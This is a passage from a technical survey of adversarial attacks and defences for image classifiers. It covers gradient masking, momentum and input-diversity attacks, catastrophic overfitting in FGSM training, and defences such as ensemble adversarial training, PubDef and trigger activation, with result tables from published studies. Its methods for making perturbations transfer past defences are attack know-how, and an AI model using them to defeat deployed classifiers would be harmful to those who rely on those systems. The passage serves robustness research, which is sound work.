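To find out which solution training had reached, they took the network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained with the least-likely-label attack. They compared its loss after a single-step attack with its loss after an iterative attack, which they used as an estimate of the unknown maximum. On 1,000 images, the single step reached on average 19% of the iterative attack's loss on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained network. The average cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations also fell, from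 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the trained one. The trained network's gradients were larger in magnitude than the ordinary network's (0.17 against 0.10), which suggests that its small single-step losses were not simply the result of a flatter loss.

The comparison was repeated on handwritten digits with FGSM, using predicted labels so that the true ones couldn't leak. Adversarial training reduced the ratio for every architecture tested, and for two of them it fell to 0%. Gradient masking is therefore distinct from label leaking, since it appears even when the attack doesn't use the true label.

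If the misleading curvature lies close to the image, an attacker may escape it by changing the image slightly before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested this with an attack that first moves every pixel value up or down at random by half the budget, then uses the other half for a single gradient step. The table gives error rates on 10,000 photographs at a budget of about 16. These rates include the mistakes made without an attack, which were 22.0% for both networks.

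| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6 | 26.6 |
| Random half-step, then one gradient step | 80.0 | 64.8 |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3 | 58.3 |

Two gradient steps were a stronger attack than a random half-step followed by a gradient step on the ordinary network, but a weaker one on the adversarially trained network. Against the adversarially trained network, a random first half-step was therefore more useful than one along the gradient at the original photograph.

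The trained network was also more vulnerable to examples computed on another network than to the white-box attack, which used its own weights. Single-step examples computed on an ordinary Inception v4 gave it an error rate of 36.3%, ten points higher than the white-box attack did. A white-box attacker can also use a surrogate network, so the white-box attack had missed adversarial examples. Examples computed on the trained network were also less effective against other networks. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those computed on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce weaker examples. If it had only taught the network to recognise a familiar attack, the examples should still have fooled other networks as often as before.

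*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* argues that iterative attacks matter less in practice because their examples seldom transfer, which gives an adversarially trained network some indirect protection from attackers without access to its weights. Transferred single-step examples already weaken that argument, and MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM weaken it further because they are iterative attacks whose examples do transfer.

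### A one-dimensional example

Consider an image with only one value, which the attacker may raise by any amount $u$ from 0 to ε. Suppose that training has left a loss that rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of $h$ and then falls back to 0:

$$J(u) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h\,u}{0.6\,\varepsilon} & 0 \le u \le 0.6\,\varepsilon, \\[2ex] \dfrac{h\,(\varepsilon-u)}{0.4\,\varepsilon} & 0.6\,\varepsilon \le u \le \varepsilon. \end{cases}$$

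Say that the network gives the wrong label wherever the loss exceeds 0.7$h$. Every change between 0.42ε and 0.72ε then produces an adversarial example.

The loss is increasing at $u = 0$, so FGSM moves the full distance to ε, where the loss is 0. An evaluator who uses FGSM therefore records a correct classification. Training on FGSM examples doesn't remove the peak between 0 and ε, because it uses only the loss at ε, which is already as low as possible.

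In this example, the image has only one value, so dividing a gradient by its L1 norm leaves +1 or −1. I-FGSM and MI-FGSM each take four steps of 0.25ε, and MI-FGSM uses a decay factor μ of 1.

| Step | I-FGSM: position | I-FGSM: loss | MI-FGSM: gradient added | MI-FGSM: accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM: position | MI-FGSM: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25ε | 0.42$h$ | +1 | 1 | 0.25ε | 0.42$h$ |
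| 2 | 0.5ε | 0.83$h$ | +1 | 2 | 0.5ε | 0.83$h$ |
| 3 | 0.75ε | 0.63$h$ | +1 | 3 | 0.75ε | 0.63$h$ |
| 4 | 0.5ε | 0.83$h$ | −1 | 2 | ε | 0 |

After the third step, both attacks have passed the peak and the gradient points back towards it. I-FGSM reverses and ends at 0.5ε, where the network misclassifies the image. MI-FGSM has accumulated three positive gradients, so one negative gradient can't reverse its direction. It continues to ε and returns the same harmless image as FGSM.

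Smaller steps don't help, because with $N$ steps of ε/$N$, MI-FGSM accumulates about 0.6$N$ positive gradients before the peak and has only 0.4$N$ steps left to cancel them. Lowering the decay factor helps. In the four-step version, any μ below about 0.54 makes the accumulated total negative at the last step, so the attack ends at 0.5ε, like I-FGSM.

MI-FGSM visited an adversarial example at 0.5ε, so it exposes the weakness as well as I-FGSM does if the attack program stores every image it visits and returns the one with the highest loss. The standard formula returns the last image, which leaves the weakness hidden. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, this loss has obscurity $h$ to FGSM and to MI-FGSM scored on its last image, but only 0.17$h$ to I-FGSM. Passing over narrow peaks is useful on a surrogate, but in a white-box test of a network with masked gradients, the evaluator may need to find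 a narrow peak.

### MI-FGSM against FGSM-trained networks

*Plug-And-Pipeline*, by Vivek, Revanur and colleagues, reports white-box results for all four attacks on the same FGSM-trained networks, and on PGD-trained networks for comparison. Each iterative attack ran for 20 steps on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8, and for 100 steps on MNIST's handwritten digits, where it could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the pixel range. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

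| Data and training | No attack | FGSM | I-FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM-trained | 91.46 | 98.30 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 3.01 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained | 81.42 | 55.62 | 52.12 | 48.87 | 53.45 |
| MNIST, FGSM-trained | 99.29 | 98.61 | 28.14 | 12.41 | 46.52 |
| MNIST, PGD-trained | 99.26 | 96.95 | 95.69 | 94.57 | 95.67 |

Robustness to FGSM doesn't carry over to MI-FGSM here. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls from 98.30% to 3.01%. The network fails because the attacker recomputes the gradient after moving, not because of momentum. Without momentum, I-FGSM lowers accuracy to 0.48% and PGD lowers it to 0.00%. Momentum makes the attack slightly weaker on CIFAR-10 and much weaker on MNIST, where the network still classifies 46.52% of the digits correctly. Testing only with FGSM and MI-FGSM would suggest that the MNIST network keeps almost half its accuracy, but the true figure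 is at most 12.41%, its accuracy under PGD.

The overshooting in the one-dimensional example could explain this. Vivek and colleagues define the result of I-FGSM as its last image and give both I-FGSM and MI-FGSM steps of ε/$N$, so either attack reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction. If they also scored MI-FGSM on its last image, then on a network with masked gradients it would often finish near the FGSM example. They didn't test this explanation. PGD's lead also has more than one possible cause. PGD starts at a random point, and on CIFAR-10 its 20 steps of size 2 add up to five times the budget, which leaves plenty of room to reverse direction.

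MI-FGSM examples can be even more misleading when they come from a surrogate. Vivek and Babu computed seven-step MI-FGSM examples for CIFAR-10 on an undefended DenseNet and tested their networks on them. The FGSM-trained network classified 86.4% correctly and the PGD-trained one 80.4%. Under white-box PGD, the same networks scored 0.1% and 47.2%. Accuracy on the transferred examples was therefore higher for a network with almost no robustness than for one with a good deal. The order was right on MNIST, where the FGSM-trained network classified 72.4% of one surrogate's examples correctly and the PGD-trained one 95.8%.

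Neither paper lists DI-FGSM among its attacks. Its random copies might help against masked gradients, though this is a conjecture. A resized image is some distance from the training image and may lie outside the misleading curvature, much as an image does after a random half-step.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A model trained on FGSM examples can resist PGD at first and lose that resistance later. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and measured its test accuracy under both attacks. For more than twenty epochs (passes through the training images), FGSM was a good substitute for the stronger PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM. Then, around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from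 43.5% to 86.7%.

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) introduced the term catastrophic overfitting for a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during FGSM training. Accuracy against FGSM rises when this happens, so an engineer who monitors only that number would mistake the collapse for an improvement.

While training a small network on MNIST with FGSM examples, Vivek and Babu tracked the loss on those examples divided by the loss on the clean originals. The ratio stays above 1 while the attack works. It rose at first, then fell quickly, and after about 2,000 batches it was below 1, so the FGSM examples had become easier for the network than the clean digits. As the ratio began to fall, the loss on FGSM examples from a separate, ordinarily trained network began to rise, the usual sign of overfitting. With PGD training, the ratio rose and then levelled off.

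The collapse doesn't require a large network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, the small pattern detectors that such a layer slides across an image. One filter can be enough to make the loss sharply curved around the training images. To measure the curvature they defined gradient alignment,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x J(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

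where $\eta$ is a random change within the budget. The value is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the budget, in which case FGSM finds the true maximum, and close to 0 if the gradient at the image tells the attacker nothing about the gradient nearby. When PGD accuracy collapsed, alignment collapsed with it.

### Random starts and smaller steps

Wong and colleagues argued that researchers had given up on FGSM training too soon. They moved each training image to a random point within the budget, took the single gradient step from there, and clipped the result to the budget. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, measured with a strong version of PGD that takes 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

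| Training attack | Step size | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 8 | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 8 | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 86.02 | 42.37 |
| FGSM from a random start | 8 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| FGSM from a random start | 10 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| FGSM from a random start | 16 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
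| Seven-step PGD | – | 82.46 | 50.69 |

With a random start and a step size of 10, single-step training came within five points of PGD training and took 12 minutes instead of 69. FGSM training therefore does not fail to carry over simply because it uses one gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues had less success with a similar method on MNIST. Training on their own randomised single-step attack gave over 90% accuracy against that attack but 18.0% against 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier method's step size and more restricted random start.

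One proposed explanation for why the random start works is that it makes the training examples more varied. Ordinary FGSM reaches only the corners of the allowed region, while a random start also produces examples from the interior. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by training with PGD but moving each example to a corner. The network kept 50.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.5% after ordinary PGD training, so training on corners alone does no harm if the corners are well chosen.

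Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation smaller. If a value starts at a random point between −ε and ε, moves by α and then stops at the limit if it reaches it, the root-mean-square size of its total change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}\,.$$

At ε = 8, this gives 7.1 for a step of 10, compared with 8 for ordinary FGSM. The straight-line approximation behind FGSM is more accurate over shorter distances. For a step of 16, the formula gives exactly 8, because a step of twice the budget takes every value to the limit whatever its random start. This fits the 0.00% in the table.

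If size is what matters, FGSM with a shorter step and no random start should work as well as FGSM with a random start. In networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped training before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 45.4% for FGSM with a step of 7, 45.6% with the random start, and 36.4% for FGSM with the full step of 8. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) also found no collapse with a step of 4, and more frequent collapse without a random start as the step grew.

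*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) instead proposes that random starts let training recover after it begins to overfit. To test this, the experimenters removed the random start and ran PGD training for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network overfitted and recovered several times and still ended with robust accuracy, while training with a random start but no PGD batches failed after about 15,000 batches. This result is compatible with the explanation based on perturbation size, since a smaller perturbation may make collapse less likely and training on a stronger attack may repair it when it happens.

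Both accounts imply that a random start has limits, and experiments confirm this. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start only delayed the collapse on CIFAR-10, from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest ε at which FGSM training works from 6 to 9, but at ε = 10 accuracy under PGD was 0%. Stopping training early avoids this drop to 0%, but at ε = 16 it gave only 22.2% accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

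### Remedies that keep the gradient useful

A more direct remedy is to penalise the curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a term to the training loss, GradAlign, that penalises low gradient alignment. FGSM training with this term did not collapse on CIFAR-10 at any budget they tried up to ε = 16, and its accuracy was close to that of ten-step PGD training. The extra gradients mean that it needs roughly three times as much compute as plain FGSM training.

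N-FGSM avoids most of that extra computation by using more noise. It typically draws the random start from a range twice as wide as the budget, takes a gradient step of size ε, and doesn't clip the result, so many training images lie outside the budget. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM and GradAlign both leave about 48% accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, and neither collapses at ε = 16. Under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, both fall to about 44% at ε = 8 and to 18% or 19% at ε = 16. Plain FGSM training gives 0% at both budgets. Both methods therefore give some real resistance to attacks not used in training, although testing with PGD alone overstates it. They also depend on their settings. When training runs for much longer at ε = 8, GradAlign needs a penalty about three times its usual size to prevent collapse.

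Other methods keep the single-step attack but change the network or the attack's starting point. Vivek and Babu used dropout, which switches off random units during training, after every non-linear layer, and gradually reduced it to zero. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45.7% accuracy under seven-step PGD, compared with 47.2% for PGD training, and an epoch took 187 seconds instead of 820. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* replaces the random start with an adversarial one. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* finds that starts chosen for each image give better robustness than random ones, but it still uses a random start with a suitable step size, which needs less computation and gives comparable results.

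Vivek and colleagues also tested their remedy against MI-FGSM. During FGSM training, they set aside a tenth of the images in some batches, computed both FGSM and I-FGSM examples from them, and penalised the network when its outputs for the two differed. This spreads the steps of I-FGSM over successive batches, so generating the attacks takes only 1.2 gradient computations per image, compared with seven for their PGD training. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 52.7% of images correctly under FGSM and 50.7% under MI-FGSM, so its resistance to FGSM carried over with a loss of two points. Accuracy was lower under I-FGSM (49.3%) and PGD (46.3%). When they trained on the same extra examples without the penalty, accuracy was 97.8% under FGSM but 0.0% under 20-step PGD, so the extra examples alone did not prevent masking.

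## Defences trained on examples from other models

FGSM training goes wrong because the network being trained also determines how strong its training examples are, so it can learn to weaken them. It can't do this if another network computes the examples. Tramèr and colleagues used this idea in ensemble adversarial training, which they designed to defend against attackers who compute their examples on a surrogate model.

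### Ensemble adversarial training

The defender first collects one or more ordinary networks that have finished training, and keeps their weights fixed. For each batch of images, the training program picks at random either one of these networks or the network in training. It computes single-step examples on the chosen network, aimed at the least likely label, and substitutes them for half of the images in the batch. If the chosen network is a fixed one with weights $\phi$, the loss on such an example is

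$$J\big(\theta,\; x^{*}(\phi),\; y\big).$$

The weights $\theta$ do not affect $x^{*}$ here, so gradient masking does not lower the loss on these examples, and the network can lower it only by classifying them better.

There are two reasons to expect a network trained on other models' adversarial examples to resist black-box attacks. The first is that adversarial examples transfer, so those computed on another network should come reasonably close to the inner maximum of adversarial training. The second comes from the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models trained on some distributions of data and used on another. Each pairing of an attack with a surrogate produces its own distribution of altered images. Tramèr and colleagues show that a network robust to the attacks used in training has bounded error on a future attack, if that attack is not "much stronger" on average. MI-FGSM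 and DI-FGSM are designed to make transferred examples stronger, so the theorem doesn't show whether the defence works against them.

The original tests used two defended versions of Inception v3. Inc-v3ens3 was trained on its own adversarial examples and those of two fixed networks, an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet. Inc-v3ens4 added a third fixed network, Inception-ResNet v2. The attacker ran five attacks on each of three networks absent from training and on all three together, for 20 combinations. The table gives error rates at a perturbation budget of about 16, including mistakes the models make without an attack.

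| Network | No attack | White-box single step | Most successful of 20 transferred attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Inception v3 | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Trained on its own single-step examples | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

The defence improved resistance to transferred examples, but it slightly reduced ordinary accuracy and reduced white-box resistance by more. Inc-v3ens4 was trained less often on its own adversarial examples and was much weaker against them, while the extra source model barely improved its resistance to transferred examples. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from using outside networks at all, rather than from using many.

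However, the strongest transferred attacks were single-step, the same kind used in training. I-FGSM and PGD transferred poorly, and none of the five attacks used momentum. The 34.0% figure is therefore weak evidence of how the defence performs against iterative attacks whose examples do transfer.

An ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 (IncRes-v2ens) finished first of 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% over the submitted attacks, compared with 97.9% on unaltered images. Dong and colleagues won both of the competition's attack tracks with MI-FGSM.

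### Momentum examples from one undefended network

Dong and colleagues attacked ordinary Inception v3 and the defended Inc-v3ens3 with the same examples, so comparing the results shows what the defence changed. The table gives the attack success rates on their 1,000 photographs for examples computed on Inception v4 at ε = 16.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Inc-v3ens3 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
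| FGSM | 32.7 | 13.7 | 58% |
| I-FGSM | 35.8 | 7.8 | 78% |
| MI-FGSM | 65.6 | 19.8 | 70% |

The number of attacks that still succeed is the count that matters to whoever runs the classifier. MI-FGSM still fools the defended network on 198 photographs, compared with 137 for FGSM and 78 for I-FGSM. An engineer who tested the network with only FGSM and I-FGSM, and took 13.7% as the highest success rate a transferred attack could reach, would have underestimated the risk.

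The momentum attack, MI-FGSM, fooled the defended network on 458 fewer photographs than the undefended one, a reduction of about 70%. FGSM fooled it on 190 fewer, or 58%. These are net figures, since some photographs may fool only the defended network. The defence therefore worked proportionally better against MI-FGSM, which was not used in training, than against FGSM, a close relative of the attack that was. MI-FGSM still had more successes than FGSM on the defended network because it had twice as many on the undefended one.

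The defence therefore does reduce the success of momentum attacks, since MI-FGSM succeeded less than a third as often with it as without it. It has much less effect on white-box iterative attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found that these produced about the same error rates on ensemble-trained networks as on the network trained on its own examples, which iterative attacks defeat. Xie and colleagues included IncRes-v2ens among the eight networks on which they computed I-FGSM examples, so the attack had access to its weights. With budgets between 4 and 16, the attack fooled the defended network on 96.4% of the images and an ordinary Inception v3, also among the eight, on 99.0%.

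The 70% is not a constant of the defence either. Both teams attacked the same pair of networks from other surrogates, and the reductions can be worked out from their success rates:

| Study | Surrogate | FGSM | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inception v4 | 58% | 78% | – | 70% | – |
| Dong and colleagues | Inception-ResNet v2 | 60% | 76% | – | 63% | – |
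| Dong and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 58% | 65% | – | 59% | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception v4 | 68% | 85% | 86% | 78% | 76% |
| Xie and colleagues | Inception-ResNet v2 | 65% | 79% | 82% | 71% | 65% |
| Xie and colleagues | ResNet-152 | 64% | 74% | 76% | 64% | 55% |

When the examples are made on ResNet-152, the defence reduces MI-FGSM's success by about the same proportion as FGSM's, and the combined attack's by less. The combined attack still fools Inc-v3ens3 on 35.2% of the photographs, nearly three times FGSM's 12.4%. Whether the defence reduces the success of momentum examples more or less than that of FGSM examples therefore depends on the surrogate, but in every row it removes more than half of the successes.

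The defence weakens input diversity most. With examples made on Inception v4, adding input diversity to I-FGSM (DI-FGSM) raised its success rate by 21.3 points on the ordinary network but by only 2.7 points, to 5.9%, on the defended one. Plain FGSM reached 8.4%, so DI-FGSM with this surrogate would have been a weaker test of the defence. Adding momentum to I-FGSM raised success on the defended network by 8.0 points, and adding both raised it by 14.4, more than the sum of their separate gains.

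Only Inc-v3ens4 was trained on examples from Inception-ResNet v2, so comparing it with Inc-v3ens3 gives some idea of how much it matters whether training included the attacker's surrogate. In tests by Dong and colleagues, MI-FGSM examples from Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inc-v3ens3 on 26.1% of the photographs and Inc-v3ens4 on 20.9%. For the other three surrogates, the two networks differed by at most 2.4 points, which suggests that the protection is specific to the surrogate. But Xie and colleagues found a different pattern with the combined attack, where the largest difference, 5.8 points, came with ResNet-152, a surrogate that neither network's training had included.

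### Six surrogates, two of them defended

Both teams also computed examples on six networks at once and tested them on a seventh. Four of the seven networks were ordinary and three were defended by ensemble training, so when a defended network was left out for testing, the examples were still computed partly on the other two defended networks. The table gives success rates on the defended network left out.

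| Study | Network left out | FGSM | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Inc-v3ens3 | 15.4 | 18.6 | – | 37.6 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | Inc-v3ens4 | 15.0 | 18.7 | – | 40.3 | – |
| Dong and colleagues | IncRes-v2ens | 6.4 | 9.9 | – | 23.3 | – |
| Xie and colleagues | Inc-v3ens3 | – | 12.9 | 36.3 | 22.8 | 44.6 |
| Xie and colleagues | Inc-v3ens4 | – | 15.1 | 35.0 | 26.1 | 44.5 |
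| Xie and colleagues | IncRes-v2ens | – | 8.8 | 30.4 | 15.8 | 39.4 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that ensemble-trained networks, the most robust on ImageNet that they knew of, are vulnerable to black-box attack. MI-FGSM's 40.3% success rate against Inc-v3ens4 with six surrogates justifies that conclusion. The best single surrogate gave 21.7%, but momentum can't be credited with the whole rise, because I-FGSM, which uses neither momentum nor input diversity, also rose from 8.9% to 18.7%. Momentum's own contribution is the difference between the two attacks on the same six surrogates, from 18.7% to 40.3%.

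The rise could have at least three causes. Dong and colleagues used more surrogates, included defended ones, and doubled the number of steps from ten to twenty. Neither team ran the same attack with only undefended surrogates, so one can't tell the causes apart. Defended surrogates alone are not enough. Tramèr and colleagues reported that examples computed on Inc-v3ens4 did not make Inc-v3ens3 vulnerable, though they did not use a momentum attack.

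Changing the surrogates also reversed the ranking of the two newer attacks. From any single undefended network, MI-FGSM did better than DI-FGSM against Inc-v3ens3, but with six surrogates DI-FGSM did better, by 36.3% to 22.8%. The two were about equal on undefended networks left out of the six. Using randomly transformed copies of the image may keep DI-FGSM from exploiting details of any one surrogate, so that it relies on what the defended networks have in common, but nobody has tested this. Extra steps helped the combined attack against undefended networks but not against defended ones.

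The two studies also report different success rates for MI-FGSM against the same network, Inc-v3ens3. It fooled the network on 37.6% of the photographs in one study and 22.8% in the other. The small difference in budget, 16 versus 15, can hardly explain the gap, but the studies also used different photographs and step sizes.

In their experiments with an L2 limit, Dong and colleagues report still higher rates, such as 66.5% for the momentum attack on Inc-v3ens4. The limit was 16 times the square root of the number of colour values, which allows every image that ε = 16 allows and many others, including images with a few very large changes. Because this threat model is more permissive, the higher rates are not evidence against a claim about ε = 16.

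### PubDef

A defender who knows which surrogates attackers are likely to use can train against those. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, assume an attacker who can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it, but can't train a network or send the target many queries. This attacker chooses from a finite list of pairs, each with one surrogate and one attack, so *PubDef* treats the problem as a game.

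In the simplest version, the defender trains a separate network against each of four surrogates and picks one of the networks at random for each image. If the attacker and defender both choose their probabilities optimally, the defender classifies 73.0% of the attacked images correctly. A single network trained on examples from all four surrogates classified between 90.4% and 96.3% correctly, depending on the surrogate used in the attack. PubDef follows this approach.

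This defence differs from ensemble adversarial training in two ways. The examples come from multi-step PGD instead of a single step, and none come from the network being trained, so the defender can compute them all in advance. For CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues chose four public models, each trained differently. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training with a limit on the largest change to any pixel value, one had adversarial training with a limit on the perturbation's L2 norm, and one was trained against image corruptions. For CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and for ImageNet, they used three models each, because public models trained with an L2 limit were hard to find.

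Each network was tested with 11 attacks on each of 24 public models, which makes 264 pairs, and scored by the most successful pair. The attacks included PGD with momentum, PGD with input diversity, and mixtures of both with other techniques. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. The last two columns are for the best public network with the same architecture and ordinary white-box adversarial training.

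| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | PubDef, no attack | PubDef, pairs used in training | PubDef, all pairs | White-box training, no attack | White-box training, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 90.3 | 88.6 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 68.8 | 32.8 |
| ImageNet | 80.4 | 78.6 | 70.6 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 36.2 |

Robustness to a few PGD pairs carried over to about 260 others with a loss of less than two points on the CIFAR datasets and 7.6 on ImageNet. The most damaging ImageNet attack combined momentum with input diversity and other image transformations, so defending against PGD leaves some weakness to the newer techniques, but not much.

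A likely reason is that the unseen attacks were not much stronger than the one used in training, which is the condition under which the theorem about ensemble adversarial training predicts success. Plain PGD did better than the average of the 11, and Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that the 264 attacks may be more alike than researchers had assumed. Combining surrogates didn't help the attacker either. With examples computed on four models at once, the best of 33 attacks left the CIFAR-10 network correct on 91.7% of the images, which made it weaker than the best attack using a single surrogate.

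The choice of surrogates for training mattered far more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10, leaving out the L2-trained model lowered accuracy under the worst pair of surrogate and attack by 28.5 points, and leaving out the corruption-trained model lowered it by 31.7. In both cases, the most successful attack came from the omitted kind of surrogate. Adding more models of the kinds already included raised accuracy by only about one point. The unseen surrogates in the main test were mostly of kinds used in training, so a surrogate of a new kind could do much more damage than they did. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that a well-funded attacker could train a private one.

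White-box PGD with enough steps reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. Under the strict definition, its robust accuracy within that budget is therefore zero, and the 88.6% figure applies only to the listed transfer attacks. A black-box random-search attack that used only the output scores reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.8% after 1,000 queries, compared with 67.3% for the network with white-box adversarial training. Adding a separate defence that uses random noise to counter such queries raised PubDef's accuracy under this attack to 79.8% but lowered its ordinary accuracy to 88.9%.

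### The trigger-activation defence

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, address the same transfer attacks without training on adversarial examples. They use a trigger $\tau$, a pattern that is the same for every image. They train a network $f$ to give the right label for $x + \tau$ and equal probabilities to all classes for the plain image $x$. When the network is in use, the defence adds the trigger to every incoming image, so the network outputs $f(x+\tau)$.

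The quickest way to raise this classifier's loss is to subtract the trigger, which returns the network to guessing. An ordinary surrogate has no such trigger, so its adversarial examples will probably point in some other direction. Yu and colleagues support this with a bound. Suppose that each value of the trigger is $+\varepsilon_t$ or $-\varepsilon_t$, that the loss at $x+\tau$ is near zero, and that it changes linearly between $x+\tau$ and $x$, where it equals the guessing loss $\log C$ for $C$ classes. Then a perturbation within ε raises the average loss to at most

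$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon_t}\,\log C .$$

For ten classes, ε = 8 and a trigger of size 64, the bound is 0.29, well below the loss of 2.30 from random guessing. But the derivation takes the perturbation outside the average over images, as if the attacker had to add the same pattern to every image, whereas MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM compute a new one for each. Under the same linear assumption, the average loss could then reach $\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x J\|_1$. This may be far larger than the bound, because gradients that differ between images partly cancel in the bound but not in this expression. The evidence for the defence therefore comes from its experiments.

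In the stronger version of the method, training also adjusts the trigger. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly at ε = 8, averaged over several surrogate and target architectures. The ImageNet figures use the first 100 classes.

| Dataset | Target | Surrogates | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | Ordinary | 19.1 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
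| CIFAR-10 | With trigger | Ordinary | 87.4 | 83.7 | 77.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | With trigger | Trained with triggers | 68.5 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| ImageNet subset | Undefended | Ordinary | 54.5 | 44.0 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet subset | With trigger | Ordinary | 73.1 | 69.5 | 63.8 |
| ImageNet subset | With trigger | Trained with triggers | 67.2 | 62.5 | 50.3 |

Training used no attack, so every attack tested here is new to the network. When the attacks are made on ordinary surrogates, the network's accuracy is about four points lower with momentum than under I-FGSM, and about ten points lower with input diversity. Without an attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 91.9%, compared with 83.3% for PGD training. However, the PGD-trained networks kept more than 81% accuracy under DI-FGSM on CIFAR-10, so the trigger is the weaker defence against input diversity on that dataset.

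The trigger defence is weaker when the attacker trains surrogates by the same method. Accuracy under DI-FGSM drops by about 21 points on CIFAR-10 and by 13.5 on the ImageNet subset. The attacker needs to know the method but not the defender's trigger. These figures are averages over surrogates, though an attacker would choose the best one. PubDef's figures are for the worst pair, so comparing the two may make the trigger defence look stronger than it is.

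Yu and colleagues do not report a standard white-box attack such as PGD, but they did use the negated trigger as a perturbation against a network with a fixed trigger of size 8. This succeeded, although it quickly stopped working as they reversed the signs of a small share of the perturbation's values. An attacker who knows $\tau$ can defeat that version at ε = 8 with the same pattern for every image, because $(x+\tau)-\tau$ is $x$, which the network classifies at chance level. An attacker could subtract only part of a larger trigger within that budget, but a white-box attacker could also compute a different perturbation for each image.

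## Defences that transform, clean or screen the input

A defender can also leave a classifier $f$ unchanged and put a program $g$ in front of it, so that the system's output for an image $x$ is $f(g(x))$. The program may resize and shift the image at random, try to remove the perturbation, or reject images that seem altered. Such defences are easy to add to an existing classifier, but they stop MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM only if $g$ makes those attacks' perturbations ineffective. An attacker who knows $g$ can look for perturbations that still work.

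### Random resizing and padding

The simplest of these defences randomly resizes and pads each photograph before classification. DI-FGSM does much the same before computing a gradient, but its frame is 330 by 330 pixels and the defence's is 331 by 331. The attacker can't know which random version the classifier receives. The defence relies on adversarial perturbations losing their effect when the image grows or shifts by a few pixels.

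Cihang Xie led the work on both this defence and DI-FGSM, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the attack borrows the defence's operations. If $t$ is a random resizing and padding, the defended system computes $f(t(x'))$, and DI-FGSM raises the surrogate's loss $J(\theta, t(x'), y)$. So whenever DI-FGSM applies the random transformation, it computes its gradient on a surrogate with almost the same defence.

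Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tested how fragile adversarial examples are by making 1,000 on Inception v3 with each of I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and the combined attack. They then shifted, scaled or rotated the finished examples and ran them through the same network. The average loss was highest on the unaltered examples, which is why transforming the input works as a defence. I-FGSM's examples started with the highest loss and lost much of it when transformed. The combined attack's examples started with the lowest loss, but it changed only slowly. Input diversity therefore makes the attack weaker on the exact image but helps it keep more of its strength when the image is altered. Differences between networks can't explain this effect, because the same network was both surrogate and target.

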